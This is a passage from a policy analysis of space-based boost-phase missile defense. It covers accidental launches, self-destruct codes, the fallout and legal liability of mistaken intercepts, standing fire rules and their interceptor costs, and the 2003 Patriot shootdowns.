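Pakistan tracked the missile for almost seven minutes but may have misjudged its origin and intended route. Indian officials said it came from near Ambala, almost 175 km from Sirsa. The Federation of American Scientists finds this more likely because India has a known BrahMos base there. Pakistani officers thought the missile had been heading for an Indian test range before it turned, but Indian defense sources said that it followed its wartime route and that something had kept it away from any programmed target. If the crew had loaded the route but not chosen a final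 target, as the Federation suggests, the missile was in effect detargeted and still landed in Pakistan.

Pakistan did not try to shoot the missile down. Its officers said that their peacetime procedures differ from those in a war or a crisis. Pakistan reportedly halted all military and civilian flights for nearly six hours and kept frontline bases on high alert until March 14.

According to Pakistani officials, India did not use its military hotline to warn them. If so, a faster hotline would not have helped. India said nothing publicly until March 11, when it blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance (DW, *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*, 2022).

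India's explanation also changed. In August 2022 the Indian Air Force blamed human error and dismissed three officers (Kadidal, *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch*). In March 2024 it told the Delhi High Court that the convoy commander had not made sure that crews disconnected the missiles' combat connectors before the convoy moved, and that the combat team had ignored warnings (The Express Tribune, *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*). The Indian government told the court that the misfire could have led to a warlike situation (The Wire, *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*). Pakistan had already rejected the inquiry's findings and asked for a joint investigation.

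The Federation of American Scientists notes that human error was also the more convenient finding for India, which had just agreed to sell the BrahMos to the Philippines for about $375 million. An official explanation of an accident may therefore be incomplete or wrong at first, and the other government has few ways to check it.

### Destroying one's own missile

India could not stop the BrahMos after launch because the missile apparently had no self-destruct device. The Federation of American Scientists says that India's nuclear-armed missiles have one, but according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, American and Russian missiles on alert do not. American controllers can destroy test missiles by remote command, as they did in July 2011 when an unarmed Minuteman III malfunctioned after leaving Vandenberg, according to *Air Force Destroys Ballistic Missile After Launch Failure*.

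Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed giving operational missiles a similar device. He argued that without one, neither country could carry out its promise in the 1971 agreement to destroy a stray weapon. His system would work as follows:

1. Radar, sensors near the silo or infrared satellites report the launch to a control center in the country that owns the missile.
2. Officials with the authority to order a launch determine that nobody ordered this one.
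3. They send a secret code to the missile through a satellite. Frankel calculated that a 12-watt transmitter in geostationary orbit would be powerful enough.
4. The missile or warhead compares the code with its own copy and destroys itself if they match.
5. The owners give the target country the time, position and path of the missile so that it can confirm the destruction.

Officials would probably need longer than the boost phase to complete the second step, so Frankel expected most warheads to be destroyed in midcourse. A boost-phase interceptor would have to fire long before then. If the defender knew that Russia had such devices, it would expect less benefit from an intercept, but at 75 seconds it could not know whether the devices would work or whether anyone in Moscow would use them.

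The target country would also have to believe that the warhead had been destroyed. Frankel worried that a government could fake a conventional explosion and leave the warhead intact. He suggested that the warhead could destroy itself in a very small nuclear explosion, whose X-rays other countries' satellites could detect. This looks less attractive now than in 1990, because a nuclear explosion in space could damage satellites, and Starlink alone has more than 10,000.

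The main military objection to destruct devices is that an enemy might steal or guess the codes and destroy a country's missiles after a real launch order. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* recounts that the US Strategic Air Command refused to put the devices on operational missiles for this reason. Guessing is easy to prevent by limiting attempts. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values, so an enemy allowed only 100 attempts has about a one in 43 million chance of guessing it.

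Espionage is harder to rule out. Frankel proposed splitting each code between several sites and changing it regularly. He also proposed a second code that would permanently switch off the destruct receiver. Leaders could send it once they had irreversibly decided to attack, so that an enemy who had stolen the destruct codes could no longer use them. This answers the objection well but makes the system more complicated. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they already disliked the idea because it might make their missiles less reliable.

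A destruct device could also affect the decision to launch. Frankel thought it would make a policy of firing on warning more credible, since leaders would gain about 20 minutes to correct a mistake. But leaders who believed they could destroy a missile in flight might be quicker to fire it. The other country would see the launch and might retaliate before the destruct signal went out. Frankel considered such recklessness unlikely, given how leaders had behaved during the previous 40 years.

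The device would probably work better against accidental launches than unauthorized ones, because a rogue crew with access to its missiles might be able to disconnect the receiver. Designers would have to make tampering very difficult.

According to *Strategic Weapons* (Cole, 2001), Nunn later took up the idea himself, proposing self-destruct devices as a cheaper and more effective protection than missile defense. In a 2004 speech, he urged the American and Russian presidents to take all their nuclear weapons off "hair-trigger status" (Nunn, 2004). Blair and colleagues had described a simple way to do this for missiles in silos. Maintenance crews would pin open the switches that allow the engines to ignite, and someone would have to enter each silo and remove the pins before its missile could launch.

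## What a mistaken intercept would set off

The earlier a boost-phase defense fires, the more likely it is to fire at the wrong rocket. Lair and colleagues consider a constellation that releases its interceptors 15 seconds after a launch. Releasing them that early would require a breakthrough in sensors and leave essentially no time to decide. They warn that such a constellation could intercept peaceful space launches or fire at research rockets like the one that alarmed Russian crews in 1995. A recent Congressional Budget Office cost estimate appears to assume a similar release time. The consequences of a mistaken intercept would depend partly on the rocket, because a country that lost a satellite launcher would have different evidence and fears from one that lost a test missile.

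### A satellite launch

Suppose China launches three astronauts toward its space station, American staff enter the wrong launch window, and the defense fires an interceptor 95 seconds after liftoff. The American Physical Society's model interceptor accelerates to 4 km/s at an average of 10 g, so its motor would burn for about 40 seconds. The interceptor could hit the rocket as late as four and a half minutes after liftoff.

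Chinese controllers would know within seconds that the rocket had stopped sending data, but not why. Several rockets fail every year without being attacked. An engine failure often shows up in the data first, as falling pressure or a drift off course. A collision would probably cut off normal data without warning, which would give controllers reason to suspect an attack but would not prove it.

China's infrared warning satellites might detect the interceptor's exhaust. The American Physical Society assumes an interceptor of about 400 kg. Its thrust would be less than a twentieth of a Minuteman III's at liftoff, so its plume would be much dimmer, but it would burn above the clouds and nearly all of the air, where little would block the satellites' view. If the satellites recorded the plume, analysts could connect it with the lost rocket within minutes. Otherwise, they might need hours to find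 an American platform that was missing an interceptor, or days to recover wreckage.

North Korea has no warning satellites, so it might conclude that its own rocket had failed. American officials could then be tempted to say nothing. Silence would be risky because China, Russia or private trackers might work out what had happened, just as independent observers matched the path of China's Shiyan-33 satellite to a reported missile test.

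Even if China quickly identified the cause, it would have little reason to think a nuclear attack had begun, since losing one satellite launcher would not weaken its nuclear forces. Losing a military satellite would be more worrying, especially if it was meant to replace a reconnaissance or warning satellite during a crisis. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2026), Russia regards destroying American satellites as part of the opening salvo of a nuclear war. Russian officers who plan to start a war that way might suspect the United States of doing the same.

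The crew might survive. In 2018, an escape system carried two people to safety when their Soyuz rocket failed about two minutes after liftoff. A system like that might work if the interceptor hit a lower stage, but probably not if it hit the capsule. If the astronauts died, the Chinese government would face strong public pressure to respond, even if its officers believed the intercept was a mistake.

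### An ICBM test

Russia would probably identify the cause of a lost missile test sooner. Test missiles carry extra instruments, and radars follow them closely. The military runs the test, so nuclear commanders would also hear of the loss quickly.

Russia would also have sent the United States the launch notice that the 1988 agreement requires. The notice makes a mistaken intercept less likely, but if one happened, an American claim of error would be harder to believe.

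Russian officials already link American missile defenses to a first strike. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025) accuses unnamed nuclear powers of preparing for such a strike, after which missile defenses would stop "a radically weakened retaliatory strike". An officer who believed this could take the loss of a test missile as a sign that the United States had switched on its defenses and was about to attack.

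The same theory also gives that officer a reason to doubt it. In such a plan, the United States would strike first and save its interceptors for the missiles that survived. Shooting down a single test missile beforehand would give up surprise and leave Russia's nuclear forces intact. If Russian radars detected no incoming warheads over the next half hour, an attack would look much less likely. But commanders might feel unable to wait that long. The joint statement also objects to other nuclear powers stationing missiles abroad, a short flight time from their targets.

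China might have more to fear than Russia from the loss of a test missile. A constellation designed only for North Korea might not reach Russia's missile bases, but the American Physical Society points out that it would threaten China's missiles. After an intercept, China would have seen the defense work against its own type of missile, launched from roughly the latitudes the constellation was designed to cover.

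### Interceptors over a third country

By the time an interceptor could reach a North Korean missile, both might be over China, hundreds of kilometers inside its borders. The American Physical Society expects the defense to launch "at least several, and perhaps dozens of" interceptors over Chinese territory in response to a suspected attack. The interceptors' final stages and any kill vehicles that missed would come down in China or Russia.

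A small constellation in orbit probably could not fire dozens of interceptors, because a constellation sized to stop a single missile guarantees only one interceptor within reach. One large enough to stop ten missiles would have more within reach.

The panel concludes that the consequences of a mistaken intercept "could be very serious" and that the defense must therefore identify threats with very high confidence. It does not describe those consequences, but China could easily be alarmed. Its sensors might detect several rocket motors igniting above its northeast, followed by objects falling toward its territory, before its officers had decided what North Korea had launched. They would have no advance notice of either event. If the North Korean rocket was a satellite launcher flying south over the Yellow Sea, the intercept would happen farther from northeastern China but still close to the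 Chinese coast.

A correct decision to fire could cause similar alarm. The intercept could also leave a working warhead, which could then fall short and explode in China, Russia or Canada. The American Physical Society considers this less serious than it sounds because a nuclear war would already be under way and the warhead would probably fall in a thinly populated area, though this might not reassure the Chinese government.

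The same geography applies to missiles launched by China or Russia. The War Zone notes that a boost-phase intercept would probably happen well inside an adversary's territory. General Chance Saltzman, speaking as head of the US Space Force, presented this distance from the United States as an advantage, saying he wanted interceptors to "achieve their effects as far from the homeland" as possible.

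### What Russia and China have said

Russian and Chinese officials describe space-based interceptors as offensive weapons. In May 2025, a Chinese spokesperson said Golden Dome violated the Outer Space Treaty's principle of peaceful use, according to Air University (2025), a US Air Force institution. A year later, Presidents Xi and Putin called the project "a clear threat to strategic stability", Wang reports in *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability*.

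The criticism sharpened in September 2026, when the United States acknowledged that it had weapons in orbit, as Baptista (2026) reported in *China warns US space weapons could fuel arms race*. In Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop expanding military build-up in outer space* (2026), a Chinese spokesperson opposed any attempt to turn space into a war zone. In October, the Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov told a United Nations committee that Golden Dome was meant to allow the use of force "in space, from space or against space", the state news agency RIA Novosti reported. On December 1, President Trump said the United States was already testing weapons in space, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. Three days later, Russia's foreign ministry warned of a dangerous "point of no return", RIA Novosti reported.

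These statements are about weapons in general. The 2025 joint statement supports the peaceful use of space by all countries but does not discuss what would happen if an interceptor hit a rocket launching a satellite. The Russian Foreign Ministry's 2019 *Comment by the Information and Press Department on Space-based Elements* notes that the interceptors are meant to destroy missiles over enemy territory but does not mention satellite launches.

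The treaty that Russia and China propose would ban weapons in orbit and the use of force against objects in space, but it would not clearly protect a launch. The 2014 draft protects devices "placed in outer space", which it defines as those that have orbited the Earth or followed part of an orbit, so a satellite still on its rocket might not qualify.

Public statements are a weak guide to what commanders would do in the minutes after a loss, and Moscow and Beijing have an interest in making Golden Dome sound as dangerous as possible. China's position is also awkward if it tested its own interceptor in October, as reported. Still, both governments have told their officials for years that these interceptors are part of a plan for attack. The United States would have to overcome that belief when explaining that a defensive system had made an error.

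### How one intercept could lead to others

A country that wanted to retaliate without killing anyone could attack the interceptors in orbit. The American Physical Society expects a constellation of interceptors to be vulnerable to anti-satellite weapons. The society also describes the interceptors as potent anti-satellite weapons, perhaps able to reach satellites as high as geostationary orbit. The country's military planners could therefore argue that they had to destroy nearby interceptors to protect their warning satellites.

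If the other government used a ground-launched missile, the American defense would detect another unannounced rocket climbing at high speed. The defense might mistake it for an ICBM, as López García's program sometimes did with anti-satellite missiles, and fire again, and the other government would then have lost two rockets.

The first mistake could also make a second more likely. American officials would expect retaliation and might raise their estimate of the chance of an attack, which would change the standing order's settings. In the earlier example, the defense would fire on evidence about 12 times weaker during a crisis. The next satellite launch from the same country would therefore be at greater risk than the one just destroyed.

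The launching country might also stop publishing launch notices, in protest or because the last notice did not protect its rocket. That would remove the most useful independent evidence that a launch was harmless. A country with its own interceptors could threaten American launches in return, and China's reported test suggests that this may eventually be possible.

Escalation is not inevitable, because each step requires a government to choose retaliation or a defense to make another mistake. Governments would have chances to stop in the first hours. The danger is greatest if the defense remains in automatic mode while officials are still arguing over what it hit.

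### Self-defense by mistake

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids countries from using force against each other. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". After a mistaken intercept, no attack would have occurred, so the United States would have to argue that a reasonable belief in one was enough.

The International Court of Justice gave that argument little support in its 2003 Oil Platforms judgment, about American attacks on Iranian platforms in 1987 and 1988. The court held that the United States had to prove that an armed attack had taken place. It called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective" and left no room for the government's own discretion. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, similarly holds that a government that takes countermeasures, which are responses to wrongdoing that do not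 involve force, does so at its own risk if it misjudges the facts.

Some international lawyers would excuse an honest and reasonable mistake, as many criminal codes do for individuals who defend themselves. They have a point, since no government can wait for certainty while a missile is in flight. The objection is that the victim would then bear the consequences of the defender's error. Even under the more lenient rule, the United States would have to show that its belief was reasonable, which would be difficult if it had predicted from its own tests that most alarms would be false.

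An unlawful intercept would not automatically give the other country a right to strike back. In the same judgment, the court did not rule out that the mining of a single warship could justify self-defense, and a government might compare the loss of a rocket to that. But self-defense has to be necessary, and a prompt admission of the mistake would weaken the case that it was. If the United States had made that admission and stopped firing, there would be no continuing attack to repel, and retaliation would be an armed reprisal, which the Charter is generally understood to prohibit.

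### Space law and the bill for damage

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but not conventional interceptors. China's complaint about peaceful use is therefore stronger politically than legally, at least against merely deploying them. The legal objection to shooting down a satellite launch is stronger, because the treaty gives every country the freedom to explore and use space, requires due regard for other countries' interests, and calls for consultation before any activity that might cause harmful interference. Nobody can consult in 75 seconds, so any consultation would have to happen before the United States activated the standing order.

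The treaty calls astronauts "envoys of mankind" but has no specific rule against firing at a rocket that carries them. Civil aviation has such a rule. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, governments adopted an amendment to the Chicago Convention that bars them from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

The 1972 Liability Convention, which deals with compensation, counts a launch vehicle as part of a space object and an attempted launch as a launch, so it should cover a satellite launcher destroyed on the way up. An interceptor fired from orbit should also count as a space object. Its compensation rules depend on where the damage occurs.

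| Damage from a mistaken engagement | Who owes compensation under the Convention |
|---|---|
| Interceptor destroys a Chinese satellite launcher in flight | United States, **only if it was at fault** |
| Missed kill vehicle damages property on the ground in China | United States, regardless of fault |
| Wreckage from the collision kills someone in a third country | United States and China jointly, regardless of fault |
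| Interceptor destroys a test missile in flight | Unclear, because an ICBM may not be a space object |

The third row means that China could first have to pay for damage from an American mistake, although it could then recover a share from the United States according to fault.

The Convention does not define fault. The United States might argue that it was not at fault because its software had passed every test and the rocket had flown outside its announced window. China could answer that deliberately firing at a rocket before identifying it was itself a fault. If the two governments could not agree within a year, either could ask for a claims commission, but the commission's decision would be binding only if both had agreed to be bound by it.

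The Convention applies less clearly to a missile test, because the missile never enters orbit and lawyers disagree about whether it counts as a space object. Russia could still seek compensation under the general law of state responsibility, but it would have no special procedure for doing so. Russia might also care less about the price of the missile than about whether the United States would shoot down another.

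The Convention has rarely been used. The best-known claim under it arose after a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978. Canada asked for about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. That dispute involved an accident rather than the use of a weapon, and nobody had died.

### Whether a prompt admission could contain it

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. The Pentagon first announced that the ship had shot down a fighter. President Reagan acknowledged the airliner's loss the same day and expressed regret, but called the shooting a "proper defensive action".

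Iran maintained that the attack was deliberate. It took its case to the United Nations Security Council and the International Court of Justice and did not openly retaliate against American forces. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability.

The Vincennes case is reasonable evidence that a government can suffer a terrible loss without starting a war, even when it rejects the explanation. India's accidental missile launch into Pakistan in 2022 is similar evidence, since the two countries avoided fighting although India said nothing publicly for two days. Destroying one rocket, especially one without a crew, would probably do less harm than the Vincennes did. If the launching country saw no second shot and no incoming warheads, it would have good reasons to wait for an explanation.

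But Iran had no nuclear weapons in 1988, and the Vincennes was one ship whose captain could stop firing. An orbiting defense would still have interceptors over the other country every few minutes, under the same standing order. To make an admission believable, the United States would have to stop the system from firing at the next launch and show that it had done so. That would be hard, because an interceptor that is switched off looks the same from outside as one that is ready.

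American officials would also have to discover the mistake before they announced a success. Their first information would come from the software that had just classified the rocket as an attack, and the collision would have destroyed much of the evidence. If the White House announced within minutes that it had stopped a missile aimed at the United States, it would be accusing another nuclear power of attacking the country. A correction an hour later might sound like a cover story. It would be safer to say at first only that the United States had fired at a rocket, had not confirmed an attack and was suspending further fire.

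That message would need to reach people who could restrain their own forces. Washington and Moscow have their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, but the planned American-Chinese memorandum on crisis communication was still unsigned in mid-November. After the first message, the United States would probably have to share the sensor data and the record of the firing decision, even if these exposed weaknesses in the system. It could also promise compensation at once and argue about fault later, instead of taking nearly eight years to settle, as it did with Iran.

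## Rules for pre-authorized fire and what each condition costs

A boost-phase defense would fire under rules written long before the launch. The National Research Council concluded in 2012 that a computer program would in practice make most of the decision to intercept, and that the operators would do little more than confirm that the system seemed to be working. Civilian leaders would keep control mainly by choosing the program's conditions for firing. Each condition spares some harmless rockets but may also let an attack through or use up seconds that the interceptor needs.

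The simplest rule would be to fire at any large, accelerating rocket as soon as the defense has a firing solution, about 45 seconds after launch for a solid-fuel missile. The defense would then shoot at every satellite launcher within reach. Any condition that depends on watching a solid-fuel rocket must be checked in the roughly 30 seconds of decision time after the firing solution.

### Adding conditions one at a time

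The condition that adds the least delay, almost none, is that no launch notice matches the rocket. It prevents the system from firing on announced satellite launches and most Russian missile tests, but not on North Korea's unannounced launches or a rocket that leaves outside its announced window. An attacker could use a valid notice to disguise a weapon. A missile could also follow the corridor of an announced test, then leave it when it is too late to launch an interceptor.

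The defense could also hold fire if the software recognizes the rocket as a known space launcher. This would protect familiar rockets whose launch notices were late or missing. The list of exempt launchers would have to leave out those built from missiles. Russia's Start-1 satellite launcher, for example, is based on the Topol missile, according to Lair and colleagues, so a defense that exempted everything resembling Start-1 would also exempt the Topol. Even a careful list would let through an orbital weapon on an ordinary satellite rocket.

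Recognizing a launch takes longer than matching it to a notice. Waiting for the first stage to drop uses 15 to 20 seconds of decision time for a solid-fuel missile and about 55 for a liquid-fuel one.

The longer wait may be feasible, because slow rockets also leave more time for an intercept. A constellation that can wait 30 seconds before firing at a solid-fuel missile gives each interceptor about 90 seconds to fly. A liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 heading for Boston does not have to be hit until 260 seconds after launch, so the same constellation could in principle hold fire until about 170 seconds. By then the software would have detected the first stage separating and the plume dimming and brightening again. The constellation would have to fire earlier at a missile that could reach Alaska, though probably still after staging.

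This is a rough estimate, and liquid-fuel missiles fly lower, which would shorten the interceptors' reach. But a separate, later deadline for slowly accelerating rockets seems worthwhile. Most large satellite launchers burn liquid fuel, and a defense that already has enough interceptors for solid-fuel missiles would need few or no extra ones to wait longer before firing at liquid-fuel rockets.

A condition on heading also adds almost no delay, because under the firing doctrine that the National Research Council describes, the defense does not commit an interceptor until it can estimate the missile's heading. Holding fire on rockets that are not heading toward a defended area would spare North Korea's southbound satellite launches and Russian tests toward Kura. The software could check the angle of climb at the same time and spare North Korea's nearly vertical missile tests.

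The danger is an attack from an unexpected direction. President Putin has suggested that Russia's new Sarmat missile can reach the United States over the South Pole, and Lair and colleagues note that this route would avoid much of the American detection and defense system. Missiles can also turn after the interceptor has to launch. Paths from North Korea to the lower 48 states already span about 40 degrees. Allowing for a 20-degree turn to either side widens that to about 80 degrees, more than a fifth of the compass, and including paths to Alaska and Hawaii widens it further.

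Firing only when several rockets launch at once would prevent far more mistakes. At China's 2025 rate of 93 orbital launches a year, two would begin within five minutes of each other only about once in 12 years if launch times were random. At the worldwide rate of 325 a year, this would happen about once a year, so the rule should count only rockets from the same country. It would still not exclude every test, because Iran has launched several missiles of different types almost simultaneously in exercises, according to the National Research Council.

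The same condition would let through any attack with a single missile, which is the attack a small constellation is best able to stop. An attacker with two missiles could launch them a minute apart. The defense would then have no firing solution on the second until 105 seconds after the first launch, leaving only 40 seconds to reach the first missile if it were heading for Boston. Simultaneous launches would not cause this delay, but the defense would need more interceptors. The attacker could also launch cheap boosters without warheads, which Wright says the defense could not distinguish from real missiles in time.

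Leaders could instead keep the system switched off except during an alert. Crews of the Kinetic Energy Interceptor, the canceled ground-based system, would similarly have received "Weapons Free" status, meaning permission to fire, when commanders expected combat. Officials would arm an orbital system before any launch, so this condition would add no decision time after a launch. If they armed it for one month in ten years, it would have to classify about 9 Chinese and Russian satellite launches instead of 1,100.

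But operating the system only in crises would give up the defense against accidental launches in peacetime and against a surprise attack, which is one of Golden Dome's first priorities. Mistakes would also be confined to crises, when they are most dangerous. In the seminar slides *Golden Dome*, Lamb (2026) warns of missile defenses "turning crises into faster, more automated, more mistake-prone events," and this restriction would do nothing to avoid that.

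| Condition for firing | Mistakes it prevents | Attacks it lets through | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching launch notice | Announced satellite launches and tests | Weapons behind a valid notice | Almost none |
| Not a known space launcher | Late or unannounced flights of familiar launchers | Orbital weapons on satellite rockets | 15–20 s for solid fuel, about 55 s for liquid |
| Heading consistent with an attack | Southbound North Korean satellites, Russian tests toward Kura | Attacks over the South Pole, missiles that turn late | Almost none |
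| Several rockets at once | Nearly all single launches | **Any single missile** | The gap between launches |
| System armed only during an alert | Nearly all peacetime launches | **Surprise attacks** | None |

### Three launches under the finished rule

A standing order that used all five conditions could work as follows:

1. Officials arm the system when they declare an alert.
2. The software finds a large, accelerating rocket and calculates a firing solution.
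3. It holds fire if an unused launch notice matches the rocket.
4. It holds fire if the rocket is climbing almost vertically, or if even a 20-degree turn would not point it at a defended area.
5. It keeps watching until 75 seconds after launch if the rocket accelerates quickly, or up to 170 seconds if it accelerates slowly. It holds fire if it recognizes a known space launcher.
6. It fires if at least two rockets from the same country have passed these tests within five minutes.

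A government that wanted protection from a single missile would have to drop the last step. If it also wanted protection from surprise attacks, it would have to drop the first step too. The table compares the complete order with this looser version.

| Launch | Looser order | Complete order |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite launch from Plesetsk, outside its announced window | Probably holds fire | Holds fire |
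| Unannounced North Korean ICBM test at full range | **Fires by mistake** | Holds fire |
| Accidental launch of one armed Russian missile | Fires | Holds fire |
| Attack with one Hwasong-18 | Fires | **Misses the attack** |

In the first case, a Soyuz leaves Plesetsk 40 minutes after its announced window has closed, under a defense large enough to cover Russia. The launch matches no notice, and the heading check doesn't protect the rocket either, because it is heading almost directly toward Seattle. But the Soyuz accelerates slowly, so the software can keep tracking it. After about two minutes the rocket drops its four side boosters together, which should help distinguish it from an ICBM, and the software probably recognizes it before the deadline.

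A new solid-fuel satellite launcher would be in much more danger, because the software would have to judge an unfamiliar rocket by 75 seconds.

The second case is the unannounced North Korean test into the ocean between Hawaii and California. Because a late turn could still take the missile to either place, it meets every condition in the looser order, and the defense shoots it down. In the first 75 seconds, the defense cannot tell this missile from a single Hwasong-18 headed for San Francisco, so no conditions based on that rocket alone can both spare the test and stop the attack.

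An accidentally launched Topol would also meet the conditions of the looser order if it were on a heading that could threaten the United States. The complete order would not authorize firing at it, because it is a single missile and perhaps also because nobody has declared an alert.

### The price of waiting

Allowing more time to decide increases the number of interceptors needed, because an interceptor that leaves later cannot fly as far. Lamb's talk *The "Golden Dome"* puts the number needed to defend the continental United States against one solid-fuel ICBM at 4,000, allowing 30 seconds to assess the launch and assigning one interceptor to each target. Against ten missiles at once, the number is 40,000. Lamb does not give a matching figure for firing immediately, so finding how many interceptors those 30 seconds add requires calculations that change only the decision time.

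Barton and colleagues calculated that, with interceptors that reach 4 km/s, a 30-second pause raises the number needed from 1,600 to 3,600 against a solid-fuel missile, but only from 700 to 1,200 against a liquid-fuel one. Faster interceptors still have this problem. At 5 km/s, the pause raises the number needed against a solid-fuel missile from 1,100 to 2,600. The pause adds even more interceptors when the intercept has to happen earlier. To protect the whole country from an Iranian solid-fuel missile, the defense would have to hit it five seconds sooner than in the basic case, and the pause would then raise the number of 4 km/s interceptors from 2,000 to 5,700.

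In the basic case, the pause cuts the interceptor's flight time by only a quarter, from 120 to 90 seconds, yet more than doubles the number of interceptors. Some simple geometry explains why:

1. The interceptor accelerates at 10 g for about 40 seconds. Its average speed during that time is half its final speed, so it loses the equivalent of about 20 seconds at 4 km/s. In t seconds it therefore covers about **d = 4(t − 20)** km.
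2. It has to drop from its orbit at 300 km to an intercept at 200 km. Its reach along the ground is therefore **a = √(d² − 100²)**. This is about 387 km with 120 seconds of flight and 262 km with 90.
3. Each interceptor covers a circle with an area of πa². The constellation has to cover the band between 45 degrees north and south, and Barton and colleagues double the number of interceptors to close the gaps. This gives roughly **N = 252,000,000 / a²**.

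The formula comes within about 5 percent of both published figures, so it should be good enough to estimate the cost of other delays.

| Decision time | Approximate flight time left | Interceptors by the formula | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 120 s | 1,700 | 1,600 |
| 10 s | 110 s | 2,100 | |
| 20 s | 100 s | 2,700 | |
| 30 s | 90 s | 3,700 | 3,600 |
| 45 s | 75 s | 6,600 | |
| 60 s | 60 s | 16,000 | |

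The first ten seconds of delay require about 400 additional interceptors, and the third ten require about 1,000. Extending the delay from 45 to 60 seconds requires more than 9,000. A defense could therefore wait for a solid-fuel missile's first staging much more easily than for confirmation from headquarters.

The cost in dollars is harder to estimate. Lamb says building and launching 40,000 interceptors could cost about $1 trillion, or $25 million each. At that price, the 2,000 extra interceptors for a 30-second pause would cost $50 billion. Lair and colleagues, who deliberately chose a very low price, estimate about $4.3 million for each 4 km/s interceptor in orbit, which would bring the cost of the pause below $9 billion. They also expect about a fifth of the satellites to need replacing every year, so the pause would have a continuing cost.

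In their model, the number of extra interceptors needed when release is delayed also depends on the missile. They varied the release time, measured from the missile's launch to the interceptor's, from 15 to 45 seconds. Against four hypothetical North Korean missiles that burn for only 100 seconds, the later release raises the number of 4 km/s interceptors needed from 3,830 to 9,141, a 139 percent increase. Against 110 Chinese missiles that burn for 190 seconds, the increase is 44 percent. For Russia's Sarmat it is only 20 percent, partly because the model allows intercepts up to 100 seconds after the engines stop, when some warheads may already be on their way.

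Against some attacks, the defense has no plausible way to gain enough decision time. Lamb calculates that a missile from a submarine could strike an American city after burning for only 100 seconds. If the defense took 75 seconds to fire, the interceptor would have 25 seconds to reach the missile before burnout, and at 10 g it would travel only about 30 km in that time. A submarine near the coast is an obvious choice for a decapitation attack, so a rule that allows 30 seconds for a decision may do little to stop one.

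### Launching early and diverting later

An interceptor could instead launch as soon as the defense has identified a threat, before it knows the precise trajectory, and correct its course on the way. Priedhorsky and Wells (2026) simulated this in *Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies* and found that launching this early was useful if the interceptors received continual updates. Each interceptor could then reach farther, so the constellation could be substantially smaller. The interceptors would need motors whose thrust can vary widely in flight. The study leaves the difficult problem of detecting a launch early and reliably for later work.

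The authors know the difficulties well, since Wells co-chaired the American Physical Society's 2025 study and Priedhorsky was a member of the group.

The National Research Council reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in 2012. It considered firing an interceptor from a ship toward a likely point in the missile's flight corridor as soon as sensors detected ignition, then steering it as better data arrived. The council found that firing before about 15 seconds of tracking was "counterproductive," even if sensors detected the launch at once. The supporting analysis is in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot check it.

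The motors probably explain much of the difference. Suppose an interceptor with a conventional 40-second motor launches 15 seconds after a North Korean missile and aims for the middle of the possible paths to the lower 48 states. By burnout the missile will be about 500 km downrange, so a missile on one of the outermost paths will be nearly 180 km from the aim point. The defense learns the heading 45 seconds after the missile's launch and has about two minutes to correct the error, which takes a sideways speed of roughly 1.5 km/s. But the motor has already burned for 30 of its 40 seconds and can add only about 1 km/s more. The kill vehicle would have to supply the rest from the fuel it needs for its final approach.

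A throttleable motor could burn gently at first and save most of its thrust until the heading was clear. The two studies also use "early" differently. The National Research Council examined firing before the defense knew the heading, while Priedhorsky and Wells assume the defense has already identified the threat. Their simulations are therefore good evidence that an interceptor can launch before the defense knows exactly where to send it, but they do not help distinguish a satellite launcher from an ICBM.

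Early launch could still reduce mistakes if the defense kept assessing the rocket and could order the interceptor to miss. Wright notes that a kill vehicle needs to accelerate at about 15 g near the end of its flight. At that rate it can move about 75 meters sideways in one second, enough to miss a rocket. An interceptor fired at 45 seconds could receive the order as late as about 140 seconds, if communications were fast enough. That would triple the 30 seconds of decision time without requiring more interceptors, provided the designers did not also use the early launch to shrink the constellation.

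Such a policy would spare many satellite launchers that the software recognized late, but not a full-range missile test, which could still look like an attack at 140 seconds. Each interceptor fired and then turned away would also leave a temporary gap in the constellation, and the launching country might react to the interceptor before it turned away.

The standing order would have to specify what an interceptor does if it loses contact. If it misses by default, an attacker could protect a missile by jamming the link, and Wright says local jamming could be highly disruptive. If it hits by default, it could destroy a satellite launcher because of a broken radio.

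The military is already looking for some of the necessary hardware. U.S. Space Force's *Space-Based Interceptors for Boost-Phase Missile Defense in the Endo-Atmospheric Region* (2025) asks companies for motors that can be throttled or burn in two pulses, target updates during flight, and enough onboard autonomy to carry out the intercept. It does not mention an order to abort. It also seeks an intercept within 180 seconds of detection, but against a Hwasong-18 heading for Boston, the defense would have only about 115 seconds between detection and the last useful intercept.

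The solicitation also calls for intercepts below 120 km, an altitude that a solid-fuel ICBM probably reaches about two minutes after launch. Hitting a missile that low would leave even less time to wait before firing.

### Patriot in Iraq

Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air and missile defense system, shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, showing how rules for pre-authorized fire can fail in combat. Its software classifies aircraft and missiles by their flight paths and other features. In one mode the crew approves each shot, and in another the system can fire automatically.

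The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. As the aircraft descended, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The battery's crew sent the electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. Believing that a missile was coming straight at them, they fired, killing both airmen.

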